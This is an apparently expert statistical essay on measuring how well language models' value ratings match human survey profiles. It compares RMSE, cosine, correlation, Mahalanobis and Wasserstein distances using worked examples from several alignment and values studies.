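Shen and colleagues rejected Euclidean distance because, they write, it shrinks gaps smaller than 1. Squaring does shrink these gaps (0.1 becomes 0.01), but taking the root reverses this, so for a single value the Euclidean and Manhattan distances are identical. A better argument for their choice of absolute errors is that, with equal numbers of answers per setting, a country's MAE is the average of the MAEs for its settings. This is generally not true of RMSE.

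For DeepSeek-R1, most distances in Germany were below 0.1, while many in India were above it. On the original scale, 0.1 is 0.4 points. Only four people answered for each combination of country and setting, so if one person changed one answer by one point, the human score would move by 0.06. The distances also do not show whether people or models rated a value higher. The separate human and model ratings show, for example, that people often wanted an AI assistant to uphold national security and that the models largely rejected this.

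### What counts as a large error

An RMSE of 1 is a quarter of the range of a 1-to-5 scale, but a hundredth of the range of a 0-to-100 scale. What an RMSE means also depends on whether researchers average the answers or add them up. Andersen and Dichas add up six answers per foundation, so their scores run from 6 to 36, and an error of 3 points is half a point per question.

Dividing RMSE by the range of the scale makes results from different scales comparable, provided that the end points mean the same on both scales and that a given share of the range is an equally serious error everywhere. It can also make large errors look small, because average human scores rarely span the whole scale. For example, the first section's reordered model reverses the human order, but its RMSE of 1.96 is only 39% of the range.

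Alternatively, one can divide each difference by the human standard deviation on that axis before squaring, so that gaps count for less on values people disagree about more. The Norwegian standard deviations were 4.2 points for care, 3.8 for fairness, 4.6 for loyalty, 4.5 for authority and 5.0 for sanctity. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 6.7 points above people on sanctity, and Google's Gemma 4 scored 6.3 points above them on fairness. Qwen's gap is larger in points but smaller in standard deviations, at 1.3 against Gemma's 1.7.

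This method assumes that a standard deviation means the same above and below the average, which fails when scores cluster near one end of the scale. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, found that care scores in US and British samples clustered near the maximum and sanctity scores near the minimum. The Norwegian average for fairness is 27 out of 36, so a model's score can be at most 2.4 standard deviations too high but up to 5.5 too low. A model that overstates people's concern for fairness will therefore always have a smaller measured error than one that gives fairness the lowest possible score.

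The typical distance between two people is another possible yardstick. If $s_i$ is the human standard deviation on axis $i$, the average squared difference between two randomly chosen people on that axis is $2s_i^2$, so their typical RMSE is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i^2}$$

When the answer scale runs from low to high, Gemma 4 is closer to the average Norwegian (an RMSE of 5.5 points) than two Norwegians in the sample typically are to each other (6.3 points). Both figures are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

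However, this comparison favours the model, because an average lies in the middle of the people it summarises. Gemma 4 is further from the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is, a distance of 4.4 points (the formula without the 2). Both comparisons assume that human disagreement is the right tolerance for a model's error, so the same error will look better when people disagree more.

### Overlapping values

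RMSE gives every axis equal weight, even when two axes measure much the same thing. Suppose a model is off by 1.2 points on care and exact on two other values. Its RMSE is 0.69. If the questionnaire split care into two nearly identical axes, the model would be off by 1.2 on both, and its RMSE would rise to 0.85 without any change in its values.

Real questionnaires have a milder form of this overlap. In the Norwegian sample, care and fairness (the individualising foundations) correlate at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and sanctity (the binding foundations) correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Dividing by standard deviations doesn't correct for the overlap, because it treats each axis separately.

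Mahalanobis distance takes both the standard deviations and the correlations into account:

$$D^2 = (m-h)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(m-h)$$

Here $m-h$ is the list of signed differences, and $\Sigma$ is the human covariance matrix, a table of how much people vary on each axis and how their scores on each pair of axes vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$, gives less weight to differences along directions where people vary a lot. If the axes were uncorrelated, $D^2$ would be the sum of the squared differences, with each difference measured in standard deviations.

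When $D^2$ is calculated from care and fairness alone, a model one standard deviation too high on both has a $D^2$ of 2/(1 + 0.61), or 1.2. A model one standard deviation too high on care and one too low on fairness has a $D^2$ of 2/(1 − 0.61), or 5.1. Without the correlation of 0.61 between care and fairness, both models would have a $D^2$ of 2. The second model's $D^2$ is about four times as large as the first's because few people combine high care with low fairness.

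### Close to the average, or plausible as a person?

Andersen and Dichas chose Mahalanobis distance to penalise models for value profiles that people never have, while tolerating differences that are common among people. They gave the Norwegian questionnaire to six open-weight models. Each score is an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each. They asked every question with the answer scale in both directions and averaged the two results where a model passed an attention check both ways.

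Three models passed the check when the scale ran from low to high, though Qwen3-8B failed it when the scale was reversed. $D^2$ was 3.65 for Gemma 4, 6.26 for Qwen3-14B and 11.59 for Qwen3-8B. Andersen and Dichas then told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian from a survey panel, with a moderate moral outlook typical of the country. This lowered $D^2$ to 2.05, 2.37 and 2.69, reductions of 44%, 62% and 77%. $D^2$ is a squared distance, and the distances themselves fell by 25%, 38% and 52%.

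The direction of the answer scale had an even larger effect for two of the models. Without the Norwegian persona, Gemma 4 scored 5.42 with the scale in one direction and 2.80 in the other, and Qwen3-14B scored 8.98 and 4.42.

These numbers can be compared with the respondents' own average $D^2$, which is almost exactly equal to the number of axes, here 5. Even without the persona, Gemma 4 is closer to the Norwegian average than the average respondent is. If the human scores followed a multivariate normal distribution, about 40% of respondents would be closer to the average than Gemma 4, so by this measure its profile would not be unusual for a Norwegian. About 72% would be closer than Qwen3-14B and 96% closer than Qwen3-8B.

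Gemma 4's profile is nevertheless clearly different from the average Norwegian profile. Its care score is 6.3 points too high, while the standard error of the human average is only about 0.12 points. $D^2$ is better suited to testing whether a model could pass for one of the respondents than whether it matches their average.

The study's steering experiments show how far the answers can diverge. Andersen and Dichas computed a fixed vector from two sentences with contrasting moral content and added it to Gemma 4's internal activations. The table gives the resulting scores, with the answer scale running from low to high, and RMSEs calculated from them.

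| Profile | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | RMSE | $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | | |
| Gemma 4, unsteered | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.5 | 5.42 |
| Steered towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 7.1 | 5.67 |
| Steered towards the binding foundations | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 4.9 | 8.65 |

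Steering towards loyalty put all three binding foundations above care and fairness, the reverse of the Norwegian order. RMSE rose by more than a quarter, but the squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2$, hardly changed. The binding foundations also rise and fall together among people, so some Norwegians have similar profiles, and $D^2$ gives little weight to a shift in that direction. This is reasonable for a simulated respondent, but if the model is meant to represent the priorities of the average Norwegian, $D^2$ barely reflects the most important change, which is the reversed order.

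The profile in the last row has the lowest RMSE of the three models and the highest $D^2$. Its care score is 9.6 points below the human average, its fairness score is only 4.1 points below, and its sanctity score is above, a combination few people have.

A low $D^2$ doesn't show that a model has any priorities, either. The three models that failed the attention check gave flat or middling answers, yet their scores were close to the human averages on every foundation. A model that answered 4 to every question would have a $D^2$ of about 2.0 (calculated from the published correlations), similar to that of Gemma 4 with the Norwegian persona. RMSE can also favour flat profiles.

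Mahalanobis distance also needs more human data than the other measures. To invert the covariance matrix, researchers need more respondents than axes, and many more for a stable result. ValueCompass has 56 values and only four people per combination of country and setting, so researchers could not compute a separate $D^2$ for each combination. Profile centring also leaves the matrix without an inverse, because centred scores always add up to zero and the last one therefore follows from the others. Leaving out one axis solves this, and the result is the same whichever axis is left out.

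## How the two measures are related, with a worked example

Cosine similarity and RMSE depend on the same three sums: the squared human scores, the squared model scores and the products of matching scores. This gives two identities (equations that hold for any pair of profiles), one relating RMSE to the cosine and the other relating it to the Pearson correlation. Both split the total error into parts, but the same error can appear to have different causes depending on which identity is used.

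### The cosine identity

Write $|h|$ and $|m|$ for the lengths of the human and model profiles. The squared difference on one axis expands to $m_i^2+h_i^2-2m_ih_i$, and adding this up over all axes gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(m_i-h_i)^2=|m|^2+|h|^2-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}m_ih_i$$

By the definition of cosine similarity, the sum of products equals $|m||h|\cos(h,m)$. Substituting this, then subtracting and adding $2|m||h|$, gives

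$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(m_i-h_i)^2=(|m|-|h|)^2+2|m||h|\,\bigl(1-\cos(h,m)\bigr)$$

Dividing by $k$ turns the left side into RMSE squared. The length term, $(|m|-|h|)^2$, is the only error when both arrows point in the same direction. The angle term adds the error from pointing in different directions. It contains both lengths, so the same cosine can occur with different errors. For example, doubling every score in both profiles doubles the RMSE but leaves the cosine unchanged.

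### The correlation identity

The section on cosine similarity stated that RMSE squared is the sum of an elevation, a scatter and a shape term. The proof takes two steps. Each score is its profile's elevation plus a deviation from it, so the difference on an axis is the difference in elevation plus the difference between the two deviations. Squaring this produces a cross term, but the deviations in each profile add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel out over all axes. What remains is

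$$\text{RMSE}^2=(E_m-E_h)^2+(\text{centred RMSE})^2$$

Centred RMSE is the RMSE of two centred profiles, so the cosine identity applies to it too. The length of a centred profile is $\sqrt{k}$ times its scatter, and the cosine of two centred profiles is their Pearson correlation. Dividing by $k$ then gives

$$(\text{centred RMSE})^2=(S_m-S_h)^2+2S_mS_h(1-r)$$

Hydrologists use the same identity to diagnose models that predict river flow from rainfall. In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) divide each of the three terms by their total to find how much of the error comes from the average flow, from its variability, and from its timing and shape. They also warn that many different combinations of the three terms can produce the same total.

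### Why the two splits disagree

The table applies both identities to the human profile from the first section (4.8 for benevolence, 4.2 for self-direction, 2.4 for power) and to three altered copies with the same shape.

| Change to the human profile | Length | Angle | Elevation | Scatter | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point added to every score | 95% | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaps 1.5 times as large, same mean | 10% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
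| Every score multiplied by 1.2 | 100% | 0% | 93% | 7% | 0% |

Widening the gaps between a profile's scores leaves its priorities intact, yet the cosine identity assigns 90% of the resulting error to the angle because it measures lengths and angles from the zero of the scale. Larger gaps around the same mean turn the profile's vector away from the diagonal on which all scores are equal, but hardly lengthen it. Numbering the answers from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6 would lower the angle's share to 83%, but wouldn't change the shares for elevation, scatter and shape.

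Both splits are mathematically correct, so the choice between them depends on which has more meaningful components. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* applies several such splits to three streamflow models at 1,021 US gauges and argues that each component should represent a distinct concept, such as season or variability. By that standard, the correlation identity suits value profiles better because it separates a model's tendency to rate everything higher from its tendency to exaggerate the gaps between ratings, whereas the angle term mixes exaggerated gaps with a different order of priorities.

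### Six ratings of an ideal AI

In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) asked 376 US adults and 75 language models to rate, from 0 to 10, how important various qualities are for an AI system to have. The qualities formed six themes, including "relational integration" (building trust and cooperation with users) and "agency" (an AI choosing its own goals and purpose). The table gives the published averages.

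| Theme | Humans | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 6.93 | 9.81 | +2.88 |
| Social good | 7.25 | 9.74 | +2.49 |
| Performance | 6.73 | 9.24 | +2.51 |
| Adaptive capacity | 7.46 | 9.04 | +1.58 |
| Relational integration | 6.88 | 8.83 | +1.95 |
| Agency | 3.55 | 1.79 | −1.76 |

For these averages, the raw cosine is 0.989, an angle of about 8 degrees, and the RMSE is 2.24 points, more than a fifth of the scale. The human profile has a length of 16.17 and the model profile a length of 20.96. The squared distance between them is 30.19. The length term accounts for 22.96 of this (76%) and the angle term for 7.23 (24%).

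The correlation identity divides the mean squared error of 5.03 differently, into elevation, scatter and shape. The difference in elevation (8.08 for the models and 6.47 for people) accounts for 51% of the error, the difference in scatter (2.83 and 1.33) for 45%, and the difference in shape for 4%. Profile centring removes the elevation term and leaves a centred RMSE of 1.56. The models' ratings are spread more than twice as widely as people's, with a scatter ratio of 2.13.

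The Pearson correlation of 0.976 needs checking because both profiles contain one score far below the others. If it holds up, this looks like a clear case of over-differentiation, in which the models have the human priorities but exaggerate them. Lau and colleagues similarly conclude that most models reproduced the human ordering and some exaggerated the differences.

### The same profiles without agency

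Agency accounts for 81% of the squared deviations in the human profile and 82% in the model profile. The table shows how leaving out agency affects each measure.

| Measure | All six themes | Without agency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.976 | 0.04 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| RMSE | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Centred RMSE | 1.56 | 0.46 |
| Scatter ratio | 2.13 | 1.45 |

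Without agency, the Pearson correlation falls almost to zero. Leaving out any other theme keeps it between 0.97 and 0.99, so agency alone produces nearly all the apparent agreement in shape. The raw cosine rises slightly without agency because the remaining scores in each profile are almost equal, so both vectors lie close to the diagonal.

Much of the exaggeration also comes from agency, which people rate 3.5 points below the average of the other themes and the models rate 7.5 points below. But the difference in elevation does not depend on agency, and RMSE increases slightly when agency is excluded.

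A model profile can correlate highly with the human profile while reproducing little of its order. In every trial, four of the 75 models gave agency 0 and each of the other five themes 10. These ratings do not rank the five themes, yet their correlation with the human profile was 0.983, higher than that of the average model profile.

The Spearman correlation between the human and model rankings of all six themes is only 0.49. Adaptive capacity ranks first for people but fourth for the models, and ethics ranks first for the models but third for people. The averages support the claim that people and models both rank agency last, but not that they rank the other five themes alike.

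They also do not show that the models reject a clear human order, because the human averages for these five themes form only a weak pattern. The averages span 0.73 points, and each has a standard error of 0.11 to 0.13. Ethics and relational integration are 0.05 apart, so another sample could easily rank them in the opposite order.

Agency ranks low partly because the questionnaire's two agency items are strongly worded. They describe an AI that pursues "self-chosen goals beyond its original programming" and one that sets its own purpose. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this effect and suggest testing milder versions.

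The model profile is an average over 75 models, so it may not describe any one of them. Individual models' differences from the human profile can cancel out in the average, so the RMSE of the average profile is never larger than the average RMSE of the individual models. A near-zero correlation across the five themes may likewise come from averaging models that match the human order with models that reverse it.

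### Why RMSE rewards flatter profiles

A model that gave all six themes the same rating would have a centred RMSE of 1.33, equal to the human scatter. That is better than the 1.56 of the models' actual average profile, even though the actual profile correctly puts agency last. Without centring, a flat profile at the models' high elevation of 8.08 would still do better, with an RMSE of 2.08 compared with 2.24 for the actual profile.

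Rearranging the correlation identity shows why. For a fixed correlation, the squared centred RMSE equals

$$(S_m-rS_h)^2+S_h^2(1-r^2)$$

Only the first term depends on the model's scatter, and it is zero when $S_m=rS_h$. The error is therefore lowest when the model's scatter is $r$ times the human scatter, which is less than the human scatter unless the correlation is perfect. If $r$ is zero or negative, a flat profile gives the lowest error. The table shows centred RMSE for a human scatter of 1.33, as in the example.

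| Correlation | Scatter equal to the human scatter | Scatter that minimises the error | Flat profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.68 | 1.30 | 1.33 |

At a correlation of 0.9, flattening a model's profile can reduce its error only slightly. At 0.5, a model with exactly the human scatter has as much error as a flat model, which has no priorities, and halving its gaps would reduce that error. Below 0.5, the model with human scatter has more error than the flat one. Flattening can help because a gap in the wrong place adds to the error, and a smaller one adds less.

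Exaggerated gaps can also give a model a larger centred RMSE than a flat profile, even if its pattern is right. This happens when the scatter ratio is above $2r$. In the example, $2r$ is 1.95 and the scatter ratio is 2.13. The results for individual models support this, as 59 of the 75 had an average centred RMSE above 1.33. Phi4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, had a lower average of 1.30, even though its average correlation with the human profile was only 0.24. It rated agency just 0.6 points below the other themes on average.

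Hydrologists routinely use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency to compare a model with a constant prediction. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the variance of the observations. A value of 0 means the model does only as well as predicting the average flow every day, and a negative value means it does worse. For the centred ratings in the example, the efficiency is −0.39, so predicting the average rating every time would have given a smaller error.

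Gupta and colleagues derive the same optimum, with the model's scatter equal to $r$ times the observed scatter. They warn that choosing a model's settings by squared error tends to produce flows that vary too little, with peaks too low and low flows too high. Similarly, if a developer chose prompts or training settings by their RMSE against a human profile, this would tend to favour models whose priorities vary too little whenever the correlation was below 1.

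Flattening can be appropriate. When scatter is at this optimum, the regression of observed values on predicted ones has a slope of 1, which is desirable in a forecast. If a model scores one value a point above another, the human score for that value is then also a point higher on average. A cautious forecast of people's answers should therefore be flatter than the answers, but a model meant to represent how strongly people hold their priorities should not be, so the scatter ratio should be reported alongside RMSE for that purpose.

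### When everyone must use the same set of scores

A forced sort removes the reward for flattening. If every respondent must assign the same set of scores, only in a different order, then all profiles have the same elevation and the same scatter $S$. The elevation and scatter terms are zero, and the correlation identity becomes

$$\text{RMSE}^2=2S^2(1-r)$$

RMSE and the Pearson correlation can now each be calculated from the other. Budescu notes this one-to-one relation for any distance calculated after equalising level and scatter. For standardised scores, the slides from the Personality Project give the squared distance as $2(1-r)$. In hydrology, *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* (2011) reports that the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency becomes a linear function of the correlation once a model has to match the observed mean and variability.

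A full ranking is the simplest case. If the six themes are ranked from 1 to 6 by their published averages, the human and model ranks differ by 2, 0, 2, 3, 1 and 0 places. The RMSE is 1.73 places, and with $S^2=35/12$ the formula gives a correlation of 0.49, the Spearman correlation found above. Ranking discards the difference in elevation and the exaggerated gaps, which together made up 96% of the squared error in the original ratings. It also counts the 0.05-point gap between ethics and relational integration as one place, the same as the 3.18-point gap between performance and agency.

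*Beyond Value Benchmarks*, the Q-sort study introduced in the first section, imposes this restriction on 140 moral statements. People place the statements in nine columns scored from −4 to +4, which must hold 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements. Each model instead ranks all 140 statements without ties, and a fixed rule assigns the top 8 to +4, the next 12 to +3 and so on. The study's alignment results were similar whether it used the original ranks or the columns, with rank correlations of about 0.85 between the two versions.

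Every completed sort thus has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.57. Because the mean is 0, the raw cosine between any two sorts equals their Pearson correlation, $r$, and the RMSE between them is $3.02\sqrt{1-r}$. The RMSE is 3.0 columns for unrelated sorts, 2.1 for sorts that correlate at 0.5, and 4.3 for exact opposites.

At the least random temperature setting, ten repeated sorts by GPT-5.1 correlated with one another at only 0.47 on average, which the formula converts to a typical difference of 2.2 columns per statement. The study also compared the average sort of each of its 12 models, at two temperature settings, with three viewpoints identified among 35 people. Each average sort's best correlation with any of the three viewpoints had a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. For two single sorts, a correlation of 0.33 would mean an RMSE of 2.5 columns, not much better than the 3.0 for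 unrelated sorts. The wording of the prompts may explain some of this weak agreement, since GPT-5.1's average sorts correlated with the originals at only 0.10 and 0.30 when the researchers reworded the prompts.

A forced sort hides differences in elevation, and it also hides whether a model cares more or less strongly than people do about the differences between values. A respondent who considers two statements vital and the rest trivial must fill the same columns as one who sees only slight differences between all 140. An indifferent model must also produce an order, and a single sort can't show whether that order is arbitrary. Repeating the sort exposes arbitrary choices only if they vary. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B returned identical sorts every time, which could reflect firm priorities or just a fixed way of completing the task.

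The average of several different sorts has less scatter than each of them, so the exact link between RMSE and correlation no longer holds. The average of GPT-5.1's ten sorts has a scatter of 1.55, calculated from the correlations between its runs, compared with 2.14 for a single sort or an average of identical sorts. Low scatter in an average sort is therefore a sign of inconsistency between runs rather than mild priorities.

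The restriction applies to statements, not values. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* has 42 statements for one form of universalism, concern for the welfare of all people, but only one for hedonism and none for stimulation, humility or power over resources. If a researcher averaged the statement scores for each value, the average for this form of universalism could be at most 2.5, because only 8 statements fit in the top column, while hedonism could score 4. Elevation and scatter could again differ between value profiles, partly because of how many statements each value has.

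Discarding elevation and scatter does not necessarily make a questionnaire less accurate. Warrington cites two early comparisons of forced and free answers. Zuckerman found no apparent difference in effectiveness between comparable interest inventories, and Gordon found the forced version more valid for four personality traits. A forced sort removes differences in how people and models use the rating scale, which is an advantage if those differences are only response habits. But if a model's higher ratings or wider gaps reflect its values, only free ratings can show this.

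## The human reference, measurement noise and chance agreement

Wider gaps between a model's ratings than between the mean human ratings may reflect the model's values or how it uses the scale, but they can also result from averaging the human ratings. A mean profile is usually flatter than the individual profiles it summarises, because people's differing priorities partly cancel out.

### What averaging does to the human profile

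The table shows three invented people, whose scores average to the human profile from the earlier examples, and the stretched model, whose gaps are 1.5 times as large.

| Profile | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.77 |
| Person B | 3.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.45 |
| Person C | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.34 |
| Mean of the three | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.02 |
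| Stretched model | 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.53 |

The model exaggerates the priorities in the mean profile, with a scatter ratio of 1.5, but it differentiates between values about as much as an actual person does. The three people have an average scatter of 1.52, almost the same as the model's, and person A's is higher.

The scatter of a mean profile cannot exceed the average scatter of the individual profiles. Each centred profile is a vector whose length is proportional to its scatter, and the average of several vectors is never longer than their average length. The two are equal only when all the vectors point in the same direction, meaning that all the individual profiles have the same shape.

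The more people disagree, the flatter their mean profile is. If each person's profile has a scatter of $S$ and two people's profiles correlate at $\bar r$ on average, the mean profile of a large sample has a scatter of $S\sqrt{\bar r}$. A model with the same scatter as an ordinary person therefore has a scatter ratio against the mean of 1.41 when the average correlation is 0.5, and 1.83 when it is 0.3.

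This affects the ratings of an ideal AI that Lau and colleagues collected, where the scatter ratio between the average model and average human profiles was 2.13. The standard errors of the human averages, about 0.12 with 376 people, imply that individual ratings of a theme have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If ratings of different themes correlate at 0.5 across people, which is an assumption, the typical squared scatter of one person is

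$$1.33^2+2.33^2\times\tfrac{5}{6}\times(1-0.5)\approx 4.0$$

A typical person's scatter would then be about 2.0, not 1.33. The models' mean profile has a scatter of 2.83, and the average scatter of individual models must be at least that large. The models would still over-differentiate under this fairer comparison, but their scatter could be as little as 1.4 times a typical person's.

Averaging also raises correlations. Under the same simple conditions, one person's profile correlates with another's at $\bar r$ but with the mean profile at $\sqrt{\bar r}$, which is 0.71 when $\bar r$ is 0.5. In that case, a model that correlates with the human mean at 0.7 is no closer to it in shape than an ordinary respondent. Researchers who have the individual data should compare the model with the mean and also report where its scatter and correlation fall among those of individual people.

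### Comparing whole populations

A mean also hides disagreement. If half of a country rates tradition 2 and the other half rates it 6, the mean is 4, a rating nobody gave. *Do LLMs Have Values?* therefore compares distributions of profiles. Its human data are the profiles of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. Each of its 106 models answered 242 survey questions in 625 imagined situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. This produces 625 profiles per model, each covering ten values.

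The 2-Wasserstein distance between two clouds is the smallest root mean square distance by which one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other. The study treats every cloud as a multivariate normal distribution, which makes the distance depend only on the mean profiles, $\mu$, and the covariance matrices, $\Sigma$:

$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_m-\mu_h\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_m+\Sigma_h-2\bigl(\Sigma_m^{1/2}\Sigma_h\Sigma_m^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\right)$$

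The location shift, $\lVert\mu_m-\mu_h\rVert^2$, is the number of axes times the squared RMSE between the two mean profiles. The remaining term measures the difference in dispersion. For a single value, it is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If people average 0.6 on a value with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the location shift is 0.04 and the dispersion term is 0.0225. Their sum is 0.0625, so the distance is 0.25, and the location shift accounts for 64% of the squared distance.

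The largest distance between national samples of people was 0.484. Most models were farther than that from their closest country, and about 92% of the squared gap came from location. Eleven of 21 representative models also had less total variance than any national sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models form a narrow "value core" outside the range of human diversity.

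The yardstick of 0.484 is strict, however, because country means lie closer together than individuals do. The average distance between people in the study was 0.527. The 12 closed models were on average 0.95 from the global human mean, and the ten open models 0.75 (calculated from the listed distances). Individual models ranged from 0.41 for Hunyuan-7B to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also sorts its human respondents into five clusters. The centre of the smallest, with 10.5% of people, is 0.69 from the global mean, and six of the 22 listed models are closer to the mean than that.

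Like RMSE, the location shift does not show whether a model has different priorities or just higher scores. One human cluster, with 24% of respondents, scores low on all ten values, so elevation varies a lot in these data. In the published formulas, a person's score is an average over the questions assigned to a value, while a model's is a weighted sum in which some questions count negatively. If the calculations follow these formulas literally, part of the shift could come from the scoring.

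A more basic problem with comparing the variances is that the human spread comes from different people, while the model spread comes from one system in different imagined situations. The low variance of 11 models therefore shows that changing the situation moves their answers less than people within a country differ from one another, but it can't show how varied a population simulated by the same model would be. Each model profile also averages over the model's answer probabilities, which removes the randomness of individual answers, whereas each person's profile keeps it.

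The study also reports a displacement distance and a displacement angle for each model, which are the length and direction of the arrow from the model's centre to the human centre. Zhang and colleagues measure both on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method that is designed to keep similar profiles close together but distorts larger distances and directions. GPT-4o-mini is closer to people than GPT-4o on the map (4.7 against 5.3), but farther away on the ten values (1.14 against 0.95). GPT-4o's angle of 3 degrees is a direction on the map, so the cosine of that angle (0.999) doesn't measure how similar its profile is to the human one. To compare the profiles' directions, researchers need to calculate the cosine or correlation from the original ten scores.

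### Agreement that almost everyone shares

Most people rate benevolence above power, so almost any two human profiles agree to some extent. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, describes how normativeness, a profile's resemblance to the average profile, can confound measures of similarity between two profiles. A model can correlate highly with the people of one country only because it has the pattern found in every country.

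Removing the shared pattern requires axis centring, which subtracts from each value its own average over many people or countries. Profile centring doesn't remove it, because benevolence stays above power by the same margin and the Pearson correlation doesn't change.

In the following invented example, countries X and Y depart from the international average in exactly opposite ways. Every profile has a mean of 4.0, so the profiles do not differ in elevation.

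| Value | International average | Country X | Country Y | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Self-direction | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Security | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Tradition | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Power | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The model's Pearson correlation is 0.95 with country X and 0.94 with country Y. Subtracting the international average leaves departures of 0.0, −0.4, +0.1, +0.4 and −0.1 for country X, and +0.4, +0.1, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.3 for the model. The products of these paired departures add up to zero, so the correlation after axis centring is 0. The correlation with country Y is also 0 after centring, so all the apparent agreement came from the shared pattern.

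Axis centring leaves RMSE unchanged because it subtracts the same number from both scores on an axis, but RMSE still needs a baseline. The model's RMSE from country X is 0.37, while that of the international average, which contains nothing specific to country X, is only 0.26. The international average also has a correlation of 0.96 with country X, slightly higher than the model's. A model presented as representing a particular country should at least beat this baseline.

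In real data, removing the shared pattern typically lowers agreement without eliminating it. *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others* compares people's self-descriptions with descriptions by their mothers and friends. The overall profile correlation was 0.47 for mothers and 0.41 for friends. Distinctive agreement, which reflects how a person differs from the average, was 0.29 for mothers and 0.23 for friends.

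In preliminary work, Carlier and colleagues found that raw emotion profiles gave high Pearson correlations for all couples at all times, which made it hard to tell similar partners from dissimilar ones. So they subtracted averages, which they chose according to the question. For couples measured repeatedly, they subtracted each person's own average for each emotion, which keeps only changes over time. For couples measured once, they subtracted the men's average from men's scores and the women's average from women's. In the cross-cultural data, they subtracted the average over everyone to preserve differences between cultures.

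Researchers who study language models face a similar choice about which average to subtract. Subtracting the human average from both human and model scores keeps any bias that the models share. Subtracting the models' own average from the model scores removes this bias, but then the comparison shows only whether differences between models, or between personas given to one model, match differences between people. A model that overrates benevolence for every country could do well on this comparison, so researchers would need to report its raw errors separately.

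A model that reproduces the shared pattern, for example by ranking benevolence above power, has captured something true about people, and for a claim about human values in general that may be the main point. Vader (2025), in *Cultural Normativity Index*, studies this pattern directly by measuring how closely individuals match the average profile of their society. The same approach would show whether a model resembles a country's average more or less than the country's own members do.

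### What random error does to both measures

Once axis centring has removed the shared pattern, the remaining differences are often small, so random error matters more. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus an error that averages zero, and all the errors are independent. If the true scores on an axis are $\mu_i$ for the model and $\eta_i$ for people, and the error variances are $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_h^2$, then

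$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(m_i-h_i)^2\bigr]=(\mu_i-\eta_i)^2+\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2$$

Measurement error in either profile increases the expected squared difference between them, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel out once they are squared. Suppose a model's true profile is identical to the human one, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 points in each model score and 0.05 in each human mean. The RMSE is still about 0.40. Averaging 25 independent runs divides the model's error variance by 25, and the RMSE falls to about 0.09. Comparing a model tested once with another tested 25 times therefore favours the second.

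Random error also pulls correlations towards zero. It adds to the scatter of each profile but not, on average, to the products of matching deviations. The expected correlation is approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_mR_h},\qquad R=\frac{S^2}{S^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $R$ is a profile's reliability, the share of its squared scatter that isn't error. The table uses the same errors as before and a true correlation of 0.9.

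| True scatter of both profiles | Correlation from one run | Correlation from the mean of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, such as a raw profile | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.25, such as an axis-centred profile | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The extra scatter from measurement error can be mistaken for over-differentiation. With an error of 0.4 points, a model with a true scatter of 0.7 has an expected scatter of about 0.8. Error also inflates the scatter of individual people who answered only once, so their scatter is somewhat too high a benchmark for a model averaged over many runs.

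Models can give inconsistent answers even at a low sampling temperature. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 choose emojis for tweets five times at a temperature of 0.2, the answers to more than half of the questions were inconsistent. Answers to mathematical questions were consistent under the same settings. Choosing emojis is a different task from rating values, but both depend on judgement.

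Repeating one prompt only averages out randomness between runs. If the wording of the prompt shifts a score, every run with that wording contains the same shift. Suppose this shift has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across wordings, and scores from repeated runs of the same wording have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With 50 answers, the mean score has a standard error of 0.30 if they all come from one wording, and 0.14 if ten come from each of five wordings. Researchers should therefore spread their runs over different wordings, item orders and directions of the answer scale.

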